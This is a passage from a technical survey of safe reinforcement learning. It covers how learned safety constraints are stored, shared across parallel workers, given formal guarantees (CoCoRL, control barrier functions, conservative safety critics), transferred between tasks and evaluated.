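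Retesting 10,000 such negatives, with five attempts of up to six steps each, takes at most 300,000 simulated steps. It also requires more storage, because the program must save the simulator's complete state. The holes move in every episode, and the eight distances in the constraint network's input don't determine the whole layout. The published pseudocode for CERES has no retesting step.

### Memory replay for inferred constraints

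Inverse constraint learning has a similar problem, which Peng and Billard call constraint forgetting. They explain it with a rectangular obstacle. In the first round, the learner crosses the left side of the obstacle, and the network learns that this area is unsafe. The learner then moves away, so the next round contains no data from there, and noise in training can make the area look safe again. The risk is greatest when the learner has almost matched the expert, because the places they both visit then produce contradictory updates, which change the network unpredictably elsewhere.

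Methods that add forbidden cells to a list, such as Scobee and Sastry's, do not forget in this way because a cell stays on the list once added. A neural network has no such list and can forget. When Peng and Billard ran the method of Anwar and colleagues on a task with an irregular obstacle, the network had found most of the unsafe area by round 18 but had lost part of that area by round 26. By round 30, the learner was entering the obstacle again.

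Their remedy for the positive-unlabelled method described earlier is to save some states from each round and include them in later training. They rank the learner's states that the network classifies as unsafe and keep the lowest-scoring half, third or fifth, depending on the task. They found this better than saving whole trajectories, which also contain safe states and can make the inferred constraint too large.

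Peng and Billard tested the method with and without this memory, averaging the results over five runs. In the obstacle task without the memory, the overlap between the inferred and true unsafe regions was still oscillating after 2 million steps. The memory made little difference for the simulated ant, whose constraint was a single flat wall.

The memory relies on the network's scores, so it can store errors as well as real hazards. If the network gives a safe doorway a very low score in one round, that doorway enters the memory as an unsafe example, and later training reinforces the mistake. CERES has better evidence for some of its negatives because they come from observed crashes. A constraint buffer that prioritized those crashes would rely less on the network's scores.

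### Storing actions that led out of danger

A program can also store actions that took the agent out of danger and reuse them. *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) gives each state a danger score from 0 (safe) to 1 (failure), which might depend on the distance to the nearest obstacle. When an action lowers the score from 0.5 or more to below 0.5, the program stores the action, its reward and some features of the state in a safety buffer. These entries stay in the buffer after the policy update, whereas PPO's own data is discarded.

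After every episode, the program sorts the stored entries into groups by k-means clustering, which places each entry in the group with the nearest centre. When the agent is next in danger, the program looks for the group of similar situations. If the proposed action matches one in that group, the agent executes it. Otherwise, the agent takes the group's action that earned the highest reward.

Hsu and colleagues usually set the number of groups to the square root of the number of entries. With 10,000 entries, this gives 100 groups of about 100, so a search needs roughly 200 comparisons instead of 10,000. In a navigation task, the grouped search performed about as well as a brute-force search, with a reward of 28.4 and a failure rate of 0.45, compared with 28.5 and 0.47. With far fewer groups, dissimilar situations ended up in the same group, and the failure rate rose to 0.56.

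The next table shows the number of failures during training, relative to the worst method on each task. The third column gives results for PPO with a Lagrangian penalty and the safety buffer. Intrinsic fear is the learned penalty described earlier.

| Task | PPO with Lagrangian penalty | With safety buffer added | Intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate to a goal | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Push a box | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
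| Avoid moving obstacles | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Push a block without toppling it | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Turn a pen without dropping it | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Turn an egg without crushing it | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The buffer helped most in the navigation and pushing tasks and made no difference in the pen task. Intrinsic fear caused fewer failures in the first two tasks but earned the lowest reward of all the methods in the goal task.

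This buffer avoids the shortage of negatives because it stores only successes and keeps them all. But it offers actions to try in a dangerous state without identifying which ones to avoid, so it is not a constraint model. It also requires a danger score that rises before failure.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their method considers only one-step recoveries. An agent may brake hard for four steps near a wall and still be in the danger zone after each one. The buffer then records only the later step that takes the agent out of the zone, not the braking that saved it. They suggest storing short sequences of actions instead.

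### What parallel workers can exchange

Pham and colleagues write that CERES finds its examples through "parallel instantiations of a reinforcement learning problem". These are the task environment and the recovery environment, which add examples to the same constraint buffer and use the same constraint network. Neither the paper nor the README describes multiple workers exploring the same task and sharing what they find.

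Such workers could exchange labelled examples, gradients or network weights. A gradient lists the change to each weight computed from one batch of training data, so it is as long as the list of weights. Suppose each worker collects 1,000 pairs of 68 bytes each per round, and the constraint network has 14 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and four outputs. The network then has 5,380 weights, or about 22 kilobytes. Training on 500 batches per round would require the following traffic.

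| What each worker sends | Amount per round | When other workers benefit |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled pairs | 68 kB | After the next retraining |
| Negatives only, at one per 1,000 pairs | 68 bytes | After the next retraining |
| A gradient for every batch | 10.8 MB | After every batch, once the slowest worker has finished |
| Its trained network weights | 22 kB | After the next averaging |

Examples take little space here because the states are small. With greyscale images, 1,000 pairs would need about 7 megabytes, and the comparison would depend much more on the size of the network.

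Workers also benefit from exchanging examples when hazards are rare. If one pair in 1,000 is negative, a worker has a 37% chance of finding no negatives in a round, in which case it cannot build a balanced batch from its new data. A central program that receives all the workers' examples can build balanced batches, train one network and send the weights back to every worker.

If workers train separately and then average their weights, they can dilute what one of them has learned. Suppose one of 16 workers crashes and its network tightens a limit from 0.10 to 0.03, while the other 15 networks still output 0.10. The average of these limits is about 0.096, so the shared limit barely reflects the crash. Averaging the weights of neural networks does not average their outputs exactly, but it can dilute one worker's experience in the same way.

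Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one worker's recovery policy wrongly labels a safe passage as hopeless, all the workers may start avoiding it, and none will collect the evidence needed to correct the label. A central buffer should therefore record which worker supplied each example and how that worker determined the label.

### How parallel exploration adds accidents

Workers cannot learn from one another's accidents until the constraint network has been updated and distributed. Suppose there is a hazard that the network doesn't yet recognize, and each of 16 workers has a 10% chance of hitting it before the next update. The expected number of accidents is $16 \times 0.1 = 1.6$, and if the workers' chances are independent, the chance of at least one is

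$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 81\%.$$

A single agent could instead work through the same 16 periods in sequence, updating the network after each one. If one accident is enough for the network to learn the hazard, this agent has at most one accident, and the expected number is 0.81. Parallel training finishes the periods up to 16 times sooner but roughly doubles the expected number of accidents.

More frequent updates reduce the duplication. In the example, whenever at least one worker hits the hazard, an average of 1.96 workers hit it before the update. With ten updates in the same period, each worker's chance of hitting it between updates falls to about 1%, and the average falls to 1.08. This assumes retraining is quick and successful. On physical robots, pausing the whole group after a crash until the new constraint is ready may be worthwhile.

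If all the workers start in similar places and follow the same policy, their chances of an accident will not be independent. The expected number of accidents is still 1.6, but they tend to happen together. In the extreme case, there is a 90% chance of no accident and a 10% chance that all 16 workers crash. Starting the workers in different places makes it more likely that the rest can learn from an early crash.

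### Learning one constraint from separate demonstrations

Data owners sometimes can't share their examples. Two car companies, for instance, might want to infer the same driving rules from their customers' journeys without giving each other the recordings. *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems* (Liu and Zhu, 2022) describes how a group of learners can infer a shared constraint while each keeps its demonstrations private.

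The constraint is a weighted sum of features that the designer chooses, such as being within a metre of a pedestrian:

$$c(s,a) = \omega \cdot \phi(s,a).$$

Here $\phi$ lists the nonnegative features and $\omega$ lists their weights, each between 0 and 1. The constraint is hard because the experts' total cost must be zero, so any feature with a positive weight is forbidden.

Each learner keeps its own estimate of $\omega$ and computes a gradient from its own demonstrations. It combines this gradient with the gradient estimates it receives from the other learners to approximate the average gradient over all the data. It then updates its weights in that direction and averages them with the other learners' weights. This reduces the dilution described above because all the learners move in roughly the direction of the average gradient before they average their weights.

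For each set of constraint weights, the learners also have to estimate the experts' rewards and the resulting policy. They do this together in an inner loop of $K$ rounds, exchanging their estimates. With 16 learners and $K = 100$, each constraint update involves about 1,600 rounds of communication. The messages are short, but the delays would add up on a slow connection.

Liu and Zhu prove that the learners' constraint weights eventually agree. They also prove that the weights approach a stationary point, where no small change improves the fit, up to an error of at most

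$$\frac{\bar{M}}{\sqrt{\log K}}$$

for some constant $\bar{M}$. This bound shrinks extremely slowly. To halve it, $\log K$ has to become four times as large, so $K = 100$ would have to rise to 100 million. The learners may also agree on a wrong constraint, since a stationary point need not be the best fit and several constraints can fit the same demonstrations.

Learners that keep their recordings private can still reveal information about them. Each learner's first message about its gradient contains the total of each feature over its demonstrations, minus a prediction based on the current policy, so a recipient that can reproduce the prediction could work out the totals. A company might not want to reveal even the total for a feature such as driving over the speed limit.

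The method requires every learner to have a model of how the environment responds to actions and to receive information from all the others each time the constraint is updated. *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations* (Liu and Zhu, 2023) extends the approach to demonstrations that arrive one after another. In both papers, the learners share a constraint inferred from recorded demonstrations rather than from their own accidents.

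### Sharing experience under a given constraint

Other parallel methods require a designer to define the constraint in advance. Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained simulated cars to keep to a lane and cross an intersection. A human expert defines a risk signal that is high in unsafe states. The agents share a learned network that predicts the total future risk, but it cannot detect a hazard that the expert's signal omits.

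The method builds on constrained policy optimization (CPO), which looks for the best small change to the policy that keeps the expected risk within a limit. Sometimes no such change exists. If the current policy's risk exceeds the limit by $c$, a permitted update can correct this only if

$$c \le \sqrt{2\delta\, b^{\top} H^{-1} b},$$

where $b$ is the slope of the risk, $H$ measures how sensitive the policy's behaviour is to each of its parameters, and $\delta$ limits the size of the update. For example, if the limit is 10, the current risk is 12 and one update can reduce it by at most 1.5, CPO has no solution. It then makes a recovery update that only reduces risk. Wen and colleagues point out that this can slow learning when the policy is sound and the agent merely happened to be in a dangerous state.

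Wen and colleagues run several agents with the same policy in different parts of the environment. Each agent checks whether a valid update exists for its own samples. All the samples train the value and risk networks, but only those with a valid update train the policy. If each agent has a 40% chance of finding a valid update, the chance that at least one of four independent agents finds one is 87%, so recovery updates become less common. Wen and colleagues report fast learning and safe driving in simulation, but classify their algorithm as only approximately safe.

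Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, ran between 2,000 and 8,000 simulated environments at once. Each environment contributes only 10 steps per policy update, which makes it hard to enforce a limit on the cost of a whole episode. For most updates, no episode has just finished, and the cost of the last finished episode reflects older policies.

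They therefore start groups of environments at different points in the episode. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, 100 groups can each cover a different stretch of 10. Adding up the groups' average costs gives an estimate for a whole episode under the current policy. The states in which the groups begin still depend partly on older policies, so the algorithm corrects for this and also allows for sampling error. It requires

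$$\hat{J} + \beta + \varepsilon \le d,$$

where $\hat{J}$ is the estimated cost, $\beta$ the allowance for sampling error, $\varepsilon$ the correction for older policies and $d$ the limit. The two extra terms tighten the limit.

The table shows results for CPO with a simple simulated robot that has to reach goals among hazards. Each entry gives the average reward and then the average cost over eight runs. The cost limit is 25.

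| Environments | Without tightening | With tightening |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14.6 / 27.1 | 7.6 / 13.9 |
| 4,000 | 17.3 / 26.3 | 13.4 / 20.0 |
| 8,000 | 21.2 / 27.0 | 18.8 / 21.2 |

The cost was 55.5 when all 2,000 environments started their episodes together and the algorithm reused the cost of the last finished episode. Staggering the starts accounted for most of the reduction in cost, and tightening the constraint brought it below the limit. Tightening halved the reward with 2,000 environments but reduced it less with 8,000, because the larger sample needed a smaller allowance for error.

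For the same total number of steps, this method generally earned less reward than ordinary training with complete episodes, though it takes much less time. That suits a simulator but would be a poor choice on real equipment. Running 500 updates with 8,000 environments takes 40 million steps. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a cost of 21.2 per episode amounts to about 850,000 unsafe steps.

Lim and Yoo train one shared policy on experience pooled from all workers, but the cost function and its limit are given, and they don't train a constraint network on the accidents. Adding one would make negatives easier to collect. At one negative per 1,000 steps, 8,000 environments running 10 steps each would produce about 80 negatives per update, along with 79,920 positives. A single first-in-first-out buffer of 100,000 pairs would hold little more than one update's data, so separate stores for the two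 classes would be essential.

Labels based on later steps would also be delayed. With a look-ahead of six steps, CERES could immediately label only the first three pairs in an uninterrupted 10-step stretch as positive. The program would have to keep the other seven and join them to the next stretch from the same environment before labelling them.

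## What safety can be guaranteed

More examples and workers can improve a constraint model, but they don't guarantee that the agent will stay safe. A proof could show that every executed action obeys the learned constraint, that the learned constraint matches the true one, or that the agent avoids violations throughout training. Action projection guarantees only the first of these.

### What projection secures

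Whenever CERES projects an action, the result meets all the learned limits, and the interior point ensures that such an action exists. But early in training, CERES executes some proposals without projecting them. The maze can also change an action after projection, because it shortens any step longer than 0.1. If the interior point is zero, every shorter version of an allowed step is also allowed, but with another interior point, the shortened step may violate a limit. For example, if a limit requires the agent to move at least 0.08 to the right, a step of (0.09, 0.09) meets it, but the maze shortens that step to about (0.071, 0.071), which doesn't.

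Pham and colleagues offer no theorem about how accurate the learned limits are or how many violations occur during training. Proving one would not prove the other. Errors in the model do no harm if the agent never takes the actions the model wrongly allows, and even if the model is perfect by the end of training, the accidents that supplied its examples have already happened.

### How small errors add up

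Suppose an exposure is any occasion on which the agent proposes an unsafe action. If the model misses 1% of hazards and the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 100 exposures is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

To bring this down to 1%, the model can miss only about 0.01% of hazards.

Establishing such a low rate takes many tests. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance that a model passes all $n$ independent tests on randomly chosen hazards is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence that the miss rate is below $p$, this chance must be at most 5%.

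| Miss rate per exposure | Chance of a violation in 100 exposures | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 29,956 |

Certifying a miss rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 tests without a single failure. If one test fails, the total rises to about 47,000. Training runs can involve far more than 100 exposures to hazards. To keep the chance of any violation at 1% over a million exposures, the model could miss only one hazard in 100 million, and certifying that would take about 300 million tests. The results apply only to the version of the network that was tested, and CERES updates its network in every iteration.

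### Why a reward-seeking agent breaks the calculation

The calculation assumes that the agent encounters hazards at random, as in the tests. But an agent that seeks reward keeps repeating actions that have led to reward. Suppose there are 10,000 unsafe actions, and the model wrongly allows one of them, a shortcut. A hundred random tests have only a 1% chance of finding it, but an agent that discovers the shortcut may take it in every episode.

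This is a problem only if violating a constraint increases the agent's reward. In the maze, falling into the hole loses the agent 10 points and ends the episode, so it has a reason to avoid even the hazards that the constraint model misses. It has no such reason if the reward omits the danger, as when a robot arm gets more reward for moving quickly near glass. Inverse constraint learning always faces this problem, because it infers constraints from rewards that the expert passed up. The errors that matter most are therefore in places where the agent can get more reward. The *Road Runner* agent described earlier exploited an error of this kind.

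Low error on random tests is therefore weak evidence of safety. Stronger claims need a theorem, and every theorem has assumptions of its own.

### Mixing safe demonstrations

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL, a method for identifying whole policies that must be safe if the demonstrators' policies were. It doesn't require knowing what reward each demonstrator was pursuing. The designer chooses some features, such as speed and the distance to other cars, and CoCoRL describes each policy by the expected total of each feature over an episode, with later steps discounted. The main assumption is that every cost is a weighted sum of these features, though the weights and the limits on total cost can be unknown.

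Suppose two safe policies have feature totals of (2, 6) and (4, 2). An agent that picks one of them at random at the start of each episode has expected totals of (3, 4). For any weights $w$ and limit $\xi$ that both policies satisfy,

$$w \cdot (3,4) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot (2,6) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot (4,2) \le \xi.$$

The mixture is therefore safe. Any other policy with totals of (3, 4) is also safe, because the cost depends only on the totals. The same argument works for any number of demonstrations in any proportions, so CoCoRL certifies every policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrations' totals.

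CoCoRL does not certify a policy with feature totals of (1, 1), even though both totals are lower than in either demonstration. If the features are the gaps to the car ahead and to the kerb, lower totals mean more danger. The true rule might then be that twice the first total plus the second must be at least 8. Both demonstrations satisfy this rule with a score of 10, but (1, 1) scores only 3. A designer who knew that less of every feature is always safer could certify (1, 1), but CoCoRL does not assume this. Lindner and colleagues prove that no method can safely certify more policies without further assumptions. For any policy outside the certified set, there are rewards and constraints under which every demonstrator behaved optimally and that policy is unsafe.

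The guarantee limits a policy's expected total cost, not its cost in each episode. As with any cumulative constraint, a certified policy could be very unsafe in a few episodes and safe in the rest. However, if costs are never negative and every demonstrator's expected cost is zero, the limit is zero, so a certified policy also has zero cost and no chance of breaking the constraint.

CoCoRL also has to estimate the totals from recorded trajectories. Lindner and colleagues show that the cost of a certified policy exceeds its limit by more than $\epsilon$ with probability below $\delta$ if each demonstrator supplies more than

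$$\frac{d \log(nk/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)}$$

trajectories, where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of constraints and $k$ the number of demonstrators. With 10 features, 3 constraints, 200 demonstrators, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.05$, an error of 1 requires about 470 trajectories from each demonstrator. The largest possible total cost here is 10, so an error of 1 is substantial. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 47,000 trajectories each. The number of constraints is usually unknown, but guessing it wrongly has little effect because it appears inside the logarithm.

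To find a policy for a new task, CoCoRL turns the edges of the certified set into limits on the feature totals and passes them to a standard constrained learning algorithm. The theorem can guarantee that the final policy is safe, but it doesn't cover the policies the algorithm tries during training.

Lindner and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, with demonstrations of left and right turns at a junction and a new task of going straight on. Every policy that the search found within the certified set was safe, and returns were high with about 200 demonstrations. Sometimes the search found no such policy, and the car used a default controller that waits at the junction and earns no reward. The designer had already identified the main hazards by including indicators for crashing and leaving the road among the features, so CoCoRL learned only how much of each feature was acceptable.

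### Keeping a system inside a safe set

A control barrier function can provide safety at every moment instead of on average. Like the barrier function described earlier, it is a score $h(x)$ that is zero or more in a chosen set of states and negative outside it. For a system whose state changes at the rate $f(x) + g(x)u$ under action $u$, every state in the region must offer at least one action that satisfies

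$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the score changes. The function $\alpha$ is increasing and $\alpha(0) = 0$, for example $\alpha(h) = h$. The score may fall while it is above zero, but the maximum rate at which it may fall shrinks as it approaches zero, and at zero it cannot fall at all. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the score after $t$ seconds is at least $e^{-t}$ times its starting value. An agent that starts inside the set and always chooses an action that satisfies this condition therefore never leaves the set.

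It is hard to find a score for which a suitable action always exists. In the braking example, an agent is 0.08 units from a wall and approaching at 0.3 units per second. If the score is the distance to the wall, it is falling at 0.3 per second, but the condition allows it to fall at most 0.08 per second. No acceleration can change this rate immediately, so distance is not a valid barrier function. Distance minus stopping distance works better. Here it is $0.08 - 0.09 = -0.01$, which correctly places the agent outside the safe set. This score stays constant under full braking, so an agent that starts with a positive score can keep it positive.

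### Learning a barrier from demonstrations

Robey, Hu and colleagues learn such a score for known dynamics in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020). They draw a small ball around each demonstrated state and treat a thin layer around the union of these balls as unsafe. They then look for a smooth function that is clearly positive at demonstrated states away from the layer and clearly negative at sampled points in the layer. The function must also meet the barrier condition by a margin when the agent takes the expert's action.

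These checks cover only a finite number of points, so the proof also bounds how quickly the function changes between them. In a two-dimensional test, every point in the unsafe layer was within 0.033 of a sample, and the score at each sample was at most −0.3. If the score changes by less than $0.3/0.033 \approx 9$ per unit of distance, it must be negative throughout the layer. A similar calculation extends the barrier condition from the demonstrated states to the balls around them. Robey and colleagues verified all the conditions in this test, so the learned barrier function is provably valid there.

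The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that the dynamics are known exactly and that every ball lies inside the true safe region. If a demonstration passes close to a hazard, someone has to know this and shrink the ball or discard the point. The demonstrations also have to show how to move away from danger, which a careful expert may never need to do.

The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Placing samples about 0.0167 apart across a region one unit wide takes roughly $60^2 = 3{,}600$ points in two dimensions, but $60^6$, or about 47 billion, in six. Demonstrations help by limiting the problem to places the expert went, but the growth is still exponential.

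Robey and colleagues also trained a neural network to keep two simulated aircraft apart, a problem with six state variables. The training loss penalized failures to meet the conditions but didn't ensure that the network met them. To prove that it did, they would need upper bounds on how fast the network's output and its slope can change. Good bounds exist for the output, but for the slope they knew only a general method that estimates the bound from samples, which can miss the place where the slope changes fastest. The aircraft avoided each other from every tested starting position, but these tests don't guarantee safety. They also used the known collision distance to obtain the unsafe samples, so the network did not have to infer what counted as a collision.

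*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) allows for errors in the dynamics and in measurements, such as a position estimated from camera images. Its proof does not require exact dynamics, but someone must establish reliable upper bounds on these errors.

### Adding inverse constraint learning

Marking every state just outside the demonstrations as unsafe can rule out many safe states. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses the task to identify which unvisited states the expert was avoiding. The method starts with a reference controller that pursues the goal and ignores safety, for instance by driving straight at the target. A constraint network learns to distinguish the states this controller visits from those the expert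 visits. The method uses this network to label new trajectories as safe or unsafe, then trains a neural barrier function on the labels. The barrier function corrects the reference controller, and the corrected behaviour provides data for the next round.

The table compares this barrier with one that Yang and Sibai trained on the same trajectories with the true safety labels.

| Task | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Goal reached, inferred labels | Goal reached, true labels |
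|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car at fixed speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Four-propeller drone | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

Most of the drone's collisions seem to come from wrong labels, since the same kind of network did far better with true labels. To save time, Yang and Sibai trained the barrier only in the last round and used a coarse search for safe actions in earlier rounds. Training it in every round reduced the drone's collisions to 9.3%, which closes about half of the gap between the results with learned labels and those with true labels.

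Yang and Sibai acknowledge that neural barriers lack the correctness guarantees of exact methods. Their loss checks the barrier condition only at sampled states, so nobody has verified it between samples or confirmed that a strong enough action exists throughout the set. The labels may also be wrong. The theorem assumes that the controller responds continuously, but in these tests the program corrected the action only every 0.05 or 0.1 seconds.

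The constraint network outputs a score, and the user has to choose the threshold above which a state is considered unsafe. Performance was very sensitive to this choice. Yang and Sibai suggest trying several values and keeping the one that works best on validation data, but judging which value works best requires some way to recognize a collision.

### Bounding the chance of failure during training

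None of these theorems covers a learner that is still discovering what is dangerous. Conservative Safety Critics, which rejects actions that a deliberately pessimistic critic rates as too risky, comes closer. For each policy update, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, prove that the new policy's expected probability of failure is, with high probability, at most

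$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right).$$

Here $\chi$ is the failure probability that the designer permits, and $\zeta$ is the error from estimating failures with a limited number of samples. $\Delta$ measures how much the critic overestimates risk, and $\delta$ limits how far the policy can change in one update. Finally, $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected failure, across all states, from taking the new policy's action instead of the old policy's.

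The bound can be too loose to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.01$, the fraction inside the brackets is about 0.14. If the critic is not pessimistic, multiplying by $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ adds about 14 to the bound, which is then uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Pessimism of $\Delta \approx 0.14$ would cancel this term. Smaller policy updates also help, but $\delta$ has to shrink by a factor of 100 to make the fraction ten times smaller. If too much pessimism pushes the bound below zero, no policy can satisfy it, so the update that the theorem assumes does not exist.

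Even a tight bound permits accidents. At the 3% threshold that Bharadhwaj and colleagues use in their main experiments, 10,000 episodes could include 300 failures. They prove a separate result for a threshold that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of samples so far. The total number of failures after $T$ samples then grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{|S|\,|A|\,T},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. A hundred times as much experience therefore brings at most about ten times as many failures, so the failure rate falls towards zero. But with 10,000 states, 4 actions and a million samples, the expression is already 200,000, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The bound becomes informative only after a very long time, and it doesn't apply directly to robots with continuous states.

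In the experiments, failures still occurred with $\chi$ set to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say their theory cannot account for this error precisely. The average failure rate dropped below the chosen threshold after about 500 episodes, but on a physical robot, failures during those episodes may matter most. The agent can also exceed the critic's limit, because it executes the least risky of 100 proposed actions even if none is acceptable.

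### When a constraint carries over

One reason to learn a constraint separately from a policy is to reuse it. Reuse depends partly on identifiability, or whether perfect data would determine the constraint uniquely. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that safe demonstrations cannot distinguish the failure set from the larger backward reachable tube. The failure set contains the states in which failure has already happened, such as being inside a wall. The tube also contains the irrecoverable states described earlier.

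A policy that never hits the wall never enters the tube of irrecoverable states, because it would then hit the wall. Conversely, a policy that never enters the tube never hits the wall, because the wall is part of the tube. The same policies therefore satisfy both constraints, so an expert behaves identically under either.

Qadri and colleagues also show that inverse constraint learning recovers the tube exactly under ideal conditions. The expert and the learner must each follow the best policy for an objective that rewards randomness as well as task success, and the classifier that compares them must be perfect. In effect, such an expert has some chance of visiting every state it can safely reach, so any state it never visits must be unsafe. A handful of real demonstrations leaves many safe states unvisited, so the ambiguity described earlier returns.

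For exploration, the tube is more useful than the failure set because it lets the program intervene while the agent can still stop. The tube also carries over to a new reward if the dynamics stay the same, since whether a crash is inevitable doesn't depend on the task. But a constraint learned from limited data may be accurate only in the states the old learner tended to visit, and a new reward can lead the agent to other states.

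The tube depends on the dynamics. An agent moving at 0.3 with a maximum deceleration of 0.5 needs 0.09 units to stop, so its tube begins 0.09 units from the wall. An agent with half the braking power needs 0.18 units, so a constraint from the first agent would let it get within 0.10 units of the wall at that speed, where a crash is already certain. An agent with twice the braking power needs only 0.045 units, so the same constraint would wrongly flag states between 0.045 and 0.09 units from the wall as unsafe. CERES has the same limitation because it labels an action by whether the agent can still recover. Its limits also apply directly to actions, so they depend on the dynamics even in the fixed maze, where the agent stops immediately. If the same command moved the agent twice as far, a limit of 0.03 would permit a step of 0.06.

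CoCoRL's certificate can still hold when the dynamics change because it applies to feature totals. If the costs are the same function of the same features, totals that were safe in one environment are safe in another, whatever actions produce them. The agent's totals have to be measured in the new environment, and it may be that no policy there achieves certified totals. In a driving test, Lindner and colleagues learned constraints in an environment with defensive drivers and applied them in one with aggressive drivers. The resulting policies remained safe, while policies copied directly from the demonstrations did not.

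A learned penalty is harder to reuse in a new task than a limit. Suppose an agent may drive fast at most half of the time, and driving fast earns 1 point more per step than driving slowly. A penalty of 1 makes the two equally attractive, so driving fast all the time is also an optimal policy. If driving fast earns 2 points more in a new task, the same penalty makes driving fast all the time the best choice. A penalty of 2 would make the two equally attractive again, but under the old reward it would stop the agent from driving fast at all. The limit of one half works for both tasks. Lindner and colleagues prove that, in general, a single penalty that explains the demonstrators' behaviour in two tasks may not exist, even if both rewards are known.

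Transfer is even harder when the reward must also be inferred. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the case where the constraints are known but the reward is not. It proves that an inferred reward generalizes to new dynamics and constraints only if it equals the true reward up to an added constant, so a reward that only explains the expert's behaviour in the original environment may not transfer.

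Learned constraints have nevertheless transferred successfully in experiments, without a theorem to explain why. Anwar and colleagues reused a position limit on an ant with two disabled legs. The limit probably transferred well because the robots could stop soon after reaching it, so the tube was hardly larger than the failure set. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that its learned costs also transferred to other types of agent with different rewards. Its convergence proof covers only environments whose states can all be listed in a table. Most benchmark constraints in this area are simple limits on location.

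## Testing a learned constraint

Few of these proofs cover an agent that is still learning, so most of the evidence about learned constraints comes from experiments. An experiment that measures only one thing can mislead. Suppose three agents each train in a maze for 10,000 episodes and are then tested for 100 more, with the invented results below.

| Agent | Failures in training | Failures in 100 tests | Targets reached in 100 tests |
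|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No constraint | 3,500 | 0 | 95 |
| Learned constraint | 180 | 1 | 92 |

The agent that stands still has a perfect safety record but never does its task. The unconstrained agent fell into the hole in 80% of its first 4,000 episodes and 10% of the next 3,000, and then stopped falling. Judged only by the tests, it looks better than the constrained agent, but it failed 19 times as often during training. The constrained agent's one test failure could easily be due to chance.

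In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues found a result close to the first row. On six tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty finished with 2% of plain PPO's excess cost and essentially none of its return. They rank any agent that meets the cost limit above any agent that exceeds it, so a motionless robot ranks above one that completes every task but goes slightly over the limit.

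### What each measurement leaves out

| Measurement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Violations over the whole of training | Whether the agent learned its task |
| Violations by the finished policy | Accidents on the way there |
| Missed hazards on held-out examples | Whether the agent ever tries those actions |
| False alarms on held-out examples | Whether the task needs those actions |
| Task reward | Whether the agent earned it safely |
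| Violations under a new reward | Errors that this particular reward doesn't expose |

Even a count of violations depends on the unit. If a researcher counts the episodes that contain a violation, brushing against a wall once scores the same as spending 500 steps inside it. Counting steps avoids this. If the researcher counts only the cost over a limit, as in the excess cost figure above, and the limit is 25, an agent that takes 25 unsafe steps per episode scores the same as one that takes none.

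A failure rate can also obscure early accidents. The unconstrained agent in the example failed in 35% of its training episodes. If it trained for another 90,000 episodes without failing, the rate would drop to 3.5%, but the 3,500 accidents would still have happened. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their cost rate, and add that a run whose cost fluctuates widely can have the same rate as a steady one. A plot of total violations against training steps shows both the early accidents and the fluctuations.

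Testing the constraint model itself requires labelled examples that it was not trained on. Suppose 50 of 1,000 held-out actions are unsafe, and the model allows 10 of these and forbids 95 of the 950 safe ones. It misses 20% of the unsafe actions and raises false alarms on 10% of the safe ones. Its accuracy is 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% of a useless model that allows every action.

The held-out examples should come from maze layouts not used in training, because neighbouring steps in one trajectory are nearly identical. Their labels should come from the simulator's true rules where possible. If a weak recovery policy supplies both the training and test labels, the model scores higher for reproducing that policy's mistakes.

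Good classification doesn't ensure safe behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues tested Counterfactual KKT, the network for the half-cheetah task ranked states almost perfectly, yet that task had the smallest reduction in violations. The agent's reward determines which of the model's errors matter, so it is useful to test the constraint under a new reward. A researcher can freeze the constraint, move the target to the far side of a hazard, and count violations as a new agent learns to reach the target.

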